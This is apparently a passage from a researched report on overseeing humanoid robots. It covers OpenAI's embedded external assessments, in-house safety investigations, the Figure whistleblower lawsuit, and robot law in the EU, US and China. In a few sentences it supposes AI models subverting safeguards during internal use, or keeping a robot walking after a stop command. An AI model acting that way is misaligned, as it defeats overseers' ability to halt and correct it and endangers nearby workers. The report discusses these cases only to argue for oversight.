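None of these descriptions mentions robots. The assessments could still be relevant to robots, because OpenAI wants its general models to control them. If Apollo found that a checkpoint works around its safeguards in software, that checkpoint should not control a humanoid without further tests. Apollo will check four claims, including that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. OpenAI has not said whether internal use includes use on the robot arms in its San Francisco laboratory. An assessor will not learn from training records whether a robot's gearbox sticks or where the robot lands when it falls.

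A later assessment of robots might also copy the pilot's terms, which Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses more fully than usual. OpenAI has to approve the staff who take part, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce keeps editorial control, will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and can take disputes directly to the Safety and Security Committee, which receives the complete findings.

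Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This condition would be a serious obstacle for robotics, because a humanoid working on OpenAI's own sites could easily run on such a model. If the robot ignored a stop command, the committee would hear about it, but the contractors working next to the robot might not.

In September, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Several critics think that OpenAI has broken this promise, and Transluce writes that its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI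 has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. That seems fair, but the headline goes further than the evidence, because a body that can publish unwelcome findings and say what the company withheld has some independence. thezvi raises an objection that matters more for overseeing a robot, which is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. An assessor checking this would ask whether the company ran the failure-injection tests in its safety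 case and what it did about the failures.

### The case for one company in charge

An in-house programme has advantages for safety, including faster accident investigations. Suppose a humanoid drops a pan on a worker's foot. If one company built the robot and another supplied the model, the maker may hold the joint and grip records while the supplier holds the model's plan, and their lawyers may have to agree before engineers can combine them. A company that made everything can line up the camera images, model output and motor currents on a single timeline within hours. It might find that the planner chose a sensible grip but the fingertip sensor failed to detect the pan starting to slip.

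The same company that found the fault can withdraw the checkpoint from every robot that evening, lower the permitted load the next day and design a better fingertip over the following months. A model supplier could only retrain the model to grip harder, which might hide the fault or create a new one.

Responsibility is also easier to assign, because OpenAI would have nobody else to point to if its own humanoid hurt someone.

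All of these advantages depend on the company wanting to find the fault. Complete records help an investigation only if someone examines them, and the company that holds them decides who can. A partner has its own reasons to look for faults. In the Mercedes-Benz pilot, for example, the carmaker had reason to protect its workers and production lines, Apptronik its robot's reputation, and DeepMind its model's reputation. Any of the three could have insisted on a slower pace or left.

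Outside partners are imperfect checks. Those three companies did not disclose how many attempts lay behind the pilot's success rate. A customer protects its own staff but has little reason to publish what it learns, and it may want the robot to succeed as much as the maker does. Its scrutiny is private, but it still provides a second opinion that OpenAI would not get by using its robots on its own sites.

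Early use on the company's own premises also happens out of public view. When a humanoid kicked a boy at a show in Xinjiang, people filmed it, and journalists on several continents reported it within days. In a closed data centre, the witnesses would be employees and contractors, many of them bound by confidentiality agreements. If a robot fell near a worker without touching anyone, the only record might be in the company's files. Unless the company chose to report such falls, the robot could complete two years of internal use with no publicly known incidents, and customers could not tell whether any had occurred.

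The in-house arrangement probably makes it easier for the company to find and fix a fault once it has decided to look, but puts less pressure on it to look in the first place. OpenAI could keep the advantages of a single set of records and the power to redesign the robot while also letting someone outside the company read the records.

### Gruendel's lawsuit and Kalinowski's resignation

A lawsuit against Figure arose from a disagreement between a safety engineer and the management of an in-house programme. Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in a federal court in California in November 2025. According to Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, Gruendel says he warned the chief executive, Brett Adcock, and the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. He also says a malfunctioning robot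 had cut a gash a quarter of an inch (6 mm) deep into a steel refrigerator door.

Part of the dispute is about a safety roadmap that Figure had asked Gruendel to prepare for two prospective investors. He says he warned executives not to weaken it afterwards. He claims the company "gutted" the plan in the same month it closed a large funding round, which he thinks could have misled the investors. Figure dismissed him that September, soon after he complained, and gave what he calls a "vague" explanation about a change in business direction.

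Figure says that it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations are falsehoods, which it will discredit in court. He is seeking damages, including punitive damages, and a jury trial. There seems to be no public report of a verdict or settlement, so his allegations remain one side's claims.

Outsiders cannot easily tell which account is right, because a company would cite poor performance whether it fired a safety engineer for bad work or for unwelcome work. A dated hazard log that Gruendel's managers could not edit might settle part of the dispute by showing what he reported and what Figure did about it. The case also illustrates how little authority a senior title may carry. Gruendel had one of the highest safety jobs at the company, but by his account he could try to stop a decision only by warning the executives who had made it and, after they dismissed him, by suing.

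Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned in March 2026, citing the company's deal with the Pentagon. She objected that OpenAI had not deliberated enough about surveillance of Americans and about lethal weapons that act without human authorisation. She did not cite robot testing as a reason. Her complaint was about how the company makes decisions, and a company that hurries one kind of decision may hurry others, but this is very weak evidence about the safety of its humanoid.

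### Possible remedies

OpenAI could give a safety board the power to stop a robot's release. The *Preparedness Framework* already sets out most of the structure for this, but for robots the board would need members who understand machinery and its own access to the test records. A sensible rule would let any employee stop a robot and, if the hazard was serious, require the board's agreement before the robot returned to service, so that the person under pressure to meet the schedule could not decide alone that the problem was solved.

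Such a board can become a bottleneck. If it met once a month and had to approve every checkpoint, engineers might avoid small safety fixes because each one would mean a delay. The board could instead approve the operating domain, the protective layer on the robot and a fixed set of regression tests. Staff could then release any checkpoint that passed, and only a new task, a new place or a failed test would go back to the board. The Safety and Security Committee could take on this work, or at least hear appeals from the safety lead, as it will from Transluce.

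Outside assessors would have to examine the physical robot, but OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models, and the new embedded assessments are also about models. A robotics assessor would need to choose which cables to pull while the robot walks, see the tests that went badly and talk to the technicians who catch it when it stumbles. Those technicians are unlikely to be on a list of approved employees unless the assessor can add them.

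The assessor would also need time. Mother Jones reports that the outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face breach had six days on site in total. In six days, a fleet of 100 robots working 20 hours a day would run for 12,000 hours. If no harmful events occurred, the assessor could rule out only rates above about one per 4,000 hours. In four months, the length of time Apollo's team will stay, the same fleet would run for about 240,000 hours, enough to rule out rates above one per 80,000 hours. An assessor could find a design fault or a test that nobody had run even in a short visit, but couldn't establish that the accident rate was low.

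Incident reporting would let people outside the company see the pattern over a longer period. OpenAI already has an internal incident plan, which it describes in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Reports can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff then judge how serious each incident is, look for the cause and check whether the law requires an external report. The plan covers a broad range of AI safety incidents, so it could include robots, although the published summary does not mention them.

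Useful reports on a humanoid would cover falls, failed protective stops, dropped loads and supervisors' interventions as well as injuries. Each entry should identify the checkpoint and the hardware version. The company should also publish the total hours of operation, because twelve falls in 1,000 hours is 100 times the rate of twelve falls in 100,000 hours.

If outsiders compare only the total number of incidents reported, a company that records every stumble will look worse than one that records only broken bones. Fear can also discourage reporting. According to thezvi, OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had worked closely on the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, a technician deciding whether to report a near miss might remember them.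 A reporting scheme would therefore need a channel that the robot's own managers do not control, and a rule that nobody loses their job for using it in good faith.

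## Law and regulators

In the EU, the US and China, a company generally needs no licence to put a humanoid to work. Its legal duties begin when people start working near the robot, when the company first uses it for its intended job, and when the company sells the robot.

To see how the duties change, suppose an AI developer builds a 60 kg humanoid and uses it to carry cable in its own data centre. The robot loses its wireless link, falls, and breaks the leg of a contractor's electrician. A year later, the developer starts selling the same model for homes.

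### Testing in the developer's laboratory

While the robot is still a prototype, the law mostly protects the staff around it. In the US, the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA, the agency that enforces the act, has no standard specifically for robots, so its inspectors rely on this general duty and on broader rules, such as those on machine guards and on cutting off power during maintenance. A laboratory in San Francisco comes under California's own agency, Cal/OSHA, which requires a written injury-prevention programme and a report of any serious injury within eight hours. The prototype does not need approval from either agency.

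European employers must also assess risks to their staff under a 1989 framework directive. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, covers the design of the machine itself and replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It excludes machines "specially designed and constructed for research purposes for temporary use in laboratories". A one-off prototype fits that description, but a building full of robot arms that run day and night to produce training data fits it less well, because the arms are neither temporary nor clearly experimental.

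At a trade fair or demonstration, a company can also show a robot that does not yet meet the European rules. It has to display a sign saying so and take adequate measures to protect people. If OpenAI held its planned 2027 demonstration in Europe, it could therefore show the robot before finishing the paperwork needed to sell it.

Trials outside the laboratory are harder to classify under the law. In July 2026 the European Union amended its AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which lets member states allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in machinery. A state that does so must set detailed conditions and notify the European Commission first.

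China's Work Safety Law requires businesses that adopt new equipment to learn the equipment's safety characteristics, take protective measures and train the workers who will use it. This duty applies in both laboratories and data centres.

### Use on the developer's own sites

Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, anyone who makes a machine and puts it into service for their own use counts as a manufacturer, so a robot that a company keeps in-house must meet the same design rules as one it sells. Before its humanoid could carry cable in a European data centre, the developer would have to assess the risks, write the technical documentation, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark (the maker's statement that a product meets EU rules).

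Several of the Regulation's design requirements are directly relevant to the electrician's accident. Neither a failed wireless connection nor a fault in the control system may lead to a hazardous situation. A robot that falls on someone when its connection drops very probably breaks both requirements. A machine with "self-evolving behaviour" must also stay within its defined task and movement space. Those limits are easy to define for carrying cable along one corridor, but much harder to define for a robot that its maker advertises as able to do anything.

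A developer that has reason to think its robot breaks these rules must fix it immediately. If the robot also endangers people, the developer must tell the authorities of the country where it put the robot into service. The authorities can order corrective action and demand the documentation. They can also demand the source code if they need it to check compliance. Their strongest remedies, such as recall, are meant for products already on the market and don't suit a robot in the maker's own building well, so a labour inspector would probably be more useful there.

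The electrician's claim for compensation would come under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It makes a manufacturer liable for injuries from a defective product even if nobody proves negligence, treats software as a product, and includes companies that make products for their own use. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and, if it refuses, presume that the robot was defective. The electrician would have to go through the court to get the robot's records of safety-related decisions made by its software. The Machinery Regulation requires self-evolving machines to record these decisions and keep the data for a year, but only so that the maker can prove compliance to an authority that asks.

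The American rules are weaker at this stage. If the electrician is admitted to hospital as an in-patient, the contractor, as his employer, must tell OSHA within 24 hours. The developer, whose robot caused the injury, may not have to report anything. OSHA can cite more than one company at a shared site for breaking a specific standard, but under its field manual inspectors normally do not use the general duty against a company whose own employees were not exposed. Since no specific standard covers a falling humanoid, the developer might escape a citation if only contractors worked near the robot. Its own staff probably walk the same corridors, though, so they may have been exposed too. California's labour code also sets out the responsibilities of companies that share a worksite.

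The electrician could usually claim workers' compensation from his employer and also sue the developer. But he might have to prove negligence, because strict product liability in the US generally applies to companies that sell or otherwise distribute a product. Under China's Product Quality Law, a producer can similarly avoid liability by showing that it never put the product into circulation. In both countries he could still bring an ordinary claim for negligence or fault, but the developer would hold most of the evidence.

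### Sale to a business

In Europe, a developer that sells a robot to a warehouse operator remains responsible for its design and instructions, while the buyer, as an employer, is responsible for using it safely. If the buyer changes the robot in a way the developer did not plan, and the change creates a new hazard that requires extra protection, the buyer may take on the manufacturer's duties. This could happen if a warehouse retrains the model to throw parcels. The developer's own planned updates do not count as such a change, so a new checkpoint does not automatically restart the assessment, but the developer must still keep the robot within the rules.

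Under the Regulation, manufacturers assess their own designs unless the machine is on a special list, which does not include humanoids. An outside organisation, called a notified body, has to assess a humanoid's system only if machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function, such as detecting people and stopping the robot. Even then, the notified body examines only that system.

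The Regulation's definitions do not explain "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a network that keeps learning in use, but it may not cover one that the maker trained once and then fixed, as most robot models are between updates. This uncertainty matters especially for in-house programmes. A person detector sold separately falls into another listed category and needs outside assessment unless it follows a harmonised standard that covers all the relevant requirements. A company that builds the same detector into its own robot does not sell it separately, so on one reading of the Regulation no outsider would have to check it.

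The AI Act was supposed to add requirements for such systems, including data quality, human oversight and accuracy. The Omnibus removed machinery from the part of the Act where those requirements apply directly. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a French guide for the occupational-risk sector, explains that the Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and that these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act to show that they meet the Machinery Regulation's requirements for high-risk AI.

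Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* calls the delay in AI rules for machinery a "two-year limbo". The description is accurate, but moving machinery out of the AI Act didn't cause the delay. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules for AI in all regulated products to the same date in August 2028, so machinery would have waited that long even if it had stayed under the Act. The article also goes too far in claiming that the Machinery Regulation contains no equivalent AI-specific obligations, since the regulation already has requirements on self-evolving behaviour and record-keeping. It is right that these are much less extensive than the AI Act's.

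A larger problem is that even the new requirements will probably not cover the planner, the general model that decides what the robot does. The AI Act treats AI in a product as high-risk only if the product also needs outside assessment. If a maker uses a conventional safety computer to limit speed and distance, it can assess the whole robot itself, and the planner never becomes high-risk, even though it might put a metal bowl in a microwave. This arrangement is good engineering, and the law is right to encourage it for preventing collisions, but it leaves the planner's decisions without an outside check.

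The United States has no equivalent of the CE mark for warehouse robots. OSHA regulates the buyer, not the maker, so the buyer must determine whether the robot is safe enough for its staff. The maker's main legal incentive to make the robot safe is strict product liability, which applies once it sells the robot. In China, the Product Quality Law requires products to be free of unreasonable danger and makes producers liable for injuries caused by defects. It covers humanoids in the same way as other products.

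### Sale to a household

The home version may fall outside the Machinery Regulation. The Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if they are covered by the EU's rules on electrical or radio equipment, and a humanoid with Wi-Fi is radio equipment. It is unclear whether it is also a household appliance. That term seems to fit a robot that only washes dishes better than one that can also carry a child.

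If the exclusion applies, the maker follows the Radio Equipment Directive, which requires it to protect health and safety but lacks the machinery rules on movement space and control systems. The AI Act might then apply more directly, provided the AI meets the Act's tests for high risk, because the Omnibus left radio equipment in the part of the Act from which it removed machinery. The company could therefore face different rules for the same robot in its data centre and in a kitchen.

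The EU's General Product Safety Regulation requires consumer products to be safe and manufacturers to report accidents that cause death or serious harm to health.

In the US, the developer has to deal with the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) for the first time. A manufacturer must report to the CPSC within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard. The electrician's broken leg would probably count if the home model still falls when its link drops. The CPSC can then seek a recall. But the duty to report applies only after a product has been distributed, and there is no federal safety standard for household humanoids and no test that the robot must pass before it is sold. A company that knew of twelve falls in its data centre could therefore begin selling without reporting any of them,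 although it would have to report very soon afterwards.

Chinese law also acts mostly after the sale. Under the Civil Code, a producer that finds a defect in a product already in circulation must stop selling it, warn users or recall it, and is liable for further harm if it responds too slowly.

China is also writing standards specifically for humanoids. Its industry ministry set up a technical committee in late 2025, and in early 2026 the committee published a plan for a whole system of standards, including ones on safety and ethics. The plan does not bind manufacturers, and there appears to be no binding Chinese rule that sets a force limit or a falling test for humanoids. Any such rule would matter well beyond China, because Chinese companies made nearly 90 per cent of the humanoids sold worldwide in 2025, according to research firm Omdia's figures in Digital Trends' *The US is trying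 to kick foreign robots out*.

### The American listing of foreign-made robots

The most prominent American rule that names humanoids is about security and supply chains. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorises equipment that can emit radio signals, added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that it considers a threat to national security. The FCC (2026) cites dependence on foreign supply chains and the risk that someone could take control of the robots remotely or use them to spy on Americans.

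New models on the list cannot get the authorisation that companies need to import, market or sell them. According to a separate FCC statement, shops can keep selling models the agency had already approved, owners can keep using theirs, and the listing does not affect federal purchases. The listing also covers robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers, but not fixed industrial arms, according to the National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*.

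The Hacker News' *FCC Blocks New Foreign-Produced Robots and Power Inverters Over Cyber Risks* (2026) describes the security evidence behind the FCC's decision. One researcher could access the cameras, microphones and floor plans of thousands of household robots. Other researchers took full control of several Unitree models, including the G1, through flaws in their Bluetooth connection, and the attack could spread to nearby robots.

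But the listing depends on where a company makes the robot, not on how hard it can hit. Retailers can still sell a foreign robot if the FCC approved its model before July 2026, even if it kicks like the one in Xinjiang. The listing does not cover an American-made robot with the same kick.

An American company's robot can also count as foreign. Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List* explains that "foreign-produced" covers any robot that fails the government's Buy American test. To pass, a robot must be made in the US, and domestic components must make up more than 65 per cent of its total component cost, rising to 75 per cent in 2029.

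Actuators alone make the domestic content test hard to meet. On McKinsey's estimate of their cost, a developer that imports all of them can reach a domestic share of at most 60 per cent, so the robot fails the test even if every other part is American. Assembling the actuators in the US from imported magnets might solve the problem, because the test generally depends on where a company makes the component. This gives OpenAI a strong reason to look for American suppliers, unrelated to how safely the robot moves.

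*Digital Trends* reports that founders of robotics start-ups consider the 65 per cent threshold nearly impossible to meet at present, though Agility Robotics welcomes the protection from cheaper Chinese competitors. Robots imported only for research and development are exempt for now. Manufacturers can also ask the Department of War for an exception, but must apply by 1 January 2028.

The FCC's treatment of software updates could affect physical safety. *The Hacker News* reports that the FCC will allow software changes to robots it has already approved until at least 1 January 2029, if the changes fix security flaws or keep the robot compatible with different operating systems. The FCC's definition of robot software includes the weights of AI models. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the rule allows a new checkpoint that makes a robot move more gently around children, since this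 is not obviously a security or compatibility fix. Delaying such an update would be perverse, and the FCC may well not intend it.

### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

An ISO standard has no legal force of its own, but it can gain some in the EU. The Commission first asks a European standards organisation for a standard that covers particular legal requirements. The organisation adopts one, often by taking over an ISO text, and the Commission assesses it. If the Commission then publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and authorities must presume that a machine that follows it meets the requirements it covers. A maker may use another method but must prove that it meets those requirements.

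ISO 25785-1, the draft standard for robots that balance actively, has not reached that point. It is not due until about May 2028, so for more than a year after the Machinery Regulation starts to apply, makers of walking humanoids will have to show without it that their robots fall safely enough. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to assess risks against current technical standards in the meantime, and to consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability. Engineers can follow the draft ISO text and cite it as evidence of good practice, but it does not create the legal presumption. The standard leaves out homes, so it will not create that presumption for household versions either.

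In the US, standards mostly gain force through enforcement and lawsuits. OSHA must show that a hazard is "recognised" before it can use the general duty clause, and it can cite an industry standard as evidence. In the electrician's case, a published standard on falling humanoids would make it hard for the developer to claim that nobody in the industry knew of the danger. The CPSC must rely on a voluntary standard instead of writing its own rule if the standard would adequately reduce the risk and most manufacturers are likely to follow it. Courts usually let juries consider whether a company followed industry standards, but a company that did can still lose.

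China has both mandatory and recommended national standards, and a recommended standard can become binding if a law or contract refers to it. Under the Product Quality Law, a product that fails an applicable national or industry standard on health and safety is defective, which would make an injured person's case much easier. Buyers and insurers can also make a standard compulsory in practice in any of the three places. If a warehouse operator's insurer refuses to cover a humanoid that does not meet ISO 25785-1, the operator will probably treat the standard as mandatory.

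### Frontier AI laws and a single injury

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It does not exclude models that control robots, so it could cover a humanoid running on a very large general model. It almost certainly does not cover one running on a small vision-language-action model. By a common estimate, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of data, so a model the size of π0, with 3.3 billion parameters, would have to process about 5,000 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. SB 53 might therefore apply to OpenAI's humanoid but not to Figure's, even if both robots pose the same physical risk.

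The law's main duties concern catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. One falling humanoid could not cause harm on that scale, but an intruder who took control of thousands of them might. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, takes a similar approach. An Illinois bill of 2026, SB 3444, set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage. All three therefore leave ordinary robot accidents mainly to workplace, product and injury law.

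SB 53 has one provision with a much lower threshold, which a single injury can meet. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, and the definition includes losing control of a frontier model in a way that causes death or bodily injury. The electrician's broken leg would probably not qualify, because a dropped connection is an ordinary fault. If the model had kept the robot walking after a stop command, the developer would find it harder to justify not reporting the injury.

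The EU's rules for the most capable general models also set a low threshold for reporting. Developers of these models must report serious incidents, which include serious harm to one person's health. The Omnibus did not remove that duty.

| Law | When one injury leads to a report | Who reports, and how soon |
|---|---|---|
| US federal workplace rules | Death, in-patient hospital treatment, amputation or loss of an eye | The worker's employer, within 8 hours for a death and 24 hours for the others |
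| California's SB 53 | Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury | The model's developer, within 15 days |
| US consumer product law | The company has information pointing to a seriously hazardous defect in a product it has distributed | The manufacturer, within 24 hours |
| EU Machinery Regulation | The maker has reason to think the robot breaks the rules and endangers people | The maker, immediately |
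| EU rules for the most capable general models | An incident involving the model leads to death or serious harm to health | The model's developer, without undue delay |

None of these laws generally requires a report when a robot falls near someone without hitting them. EU law comes closest, because a near miss might give the maker reason to think its robot breaks the rules, but the maker makes that judgment. Regulators therefore learn of few of the events that would show a problem early. No law in the table requires a company to publish its robots' operating hours.

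### Whether existing law is enough

The case for leaving the law unchanged is stronger than it may seem. Heavy machines have long injured people, and general duties already cover a machine of any shape that falls on someone. Liability also gives makers a reason to prevent injuries that legislators did not foresee. Specific rules can go out of date or be wrong from the start. For example, a robot law written with factory arms in mind might have required every robot to cut its power when someone comes close, which would make a humanoid collapse next to that person.

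Overlapping rules are also expensive. According to *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026), the European Parliament argued that industrial products should be taken out of the AI Act because their makers already face heavy regulation and a second layer would duplicate costs. A small robot maker paying for two sets of assessments may have less money for testing.

Supporters of robot-specific rules can answer that general duties work best when everyone already knows what makes a machine safe. Although regulators and manufacturers have agreed for decades on how to guard a saw, they have no agreed test for how a humanoid should fall, so a maker that assesses its own robot also chooses the standard for passing. Liability is also slow, because if a fault in a household robot takes two years to appear, the company may have sold thousands before the first lawsuit reaches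 a court. With learned models, one update can also change the behaviour of every robot on the same day.

This argument is more persuasive for the US than for the EU. The Machinery Regulation already covers the developer's own data centre and gives authorities access to the documents. An American regulator, by contrast, may learn of the robot only after someone has gone to hospital. A new OSHA standard would probably come late. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2012 that OSHA had taken more than seven years on average to issue a significant standard. A narrow duty to report falls, failed stops and operating hours would be quicker to write, and regulators wouldn't yet have to decide how a humanoid should be built.

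The EU could require outside assessment of humanoids without passing a new law. The Machinery Regulation lets the Commission add a category of machine to the list that always needs such assessment if the category presents a serious inherent risk and meets one further condition, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty about how to assess a new technology. Walking humanoids seem to meet both of these further conditions today. But the Commission has to consider records of past accidents and near misses when it judges how serious the risk is, and most of those records for humanoids are still in the companies' own files.
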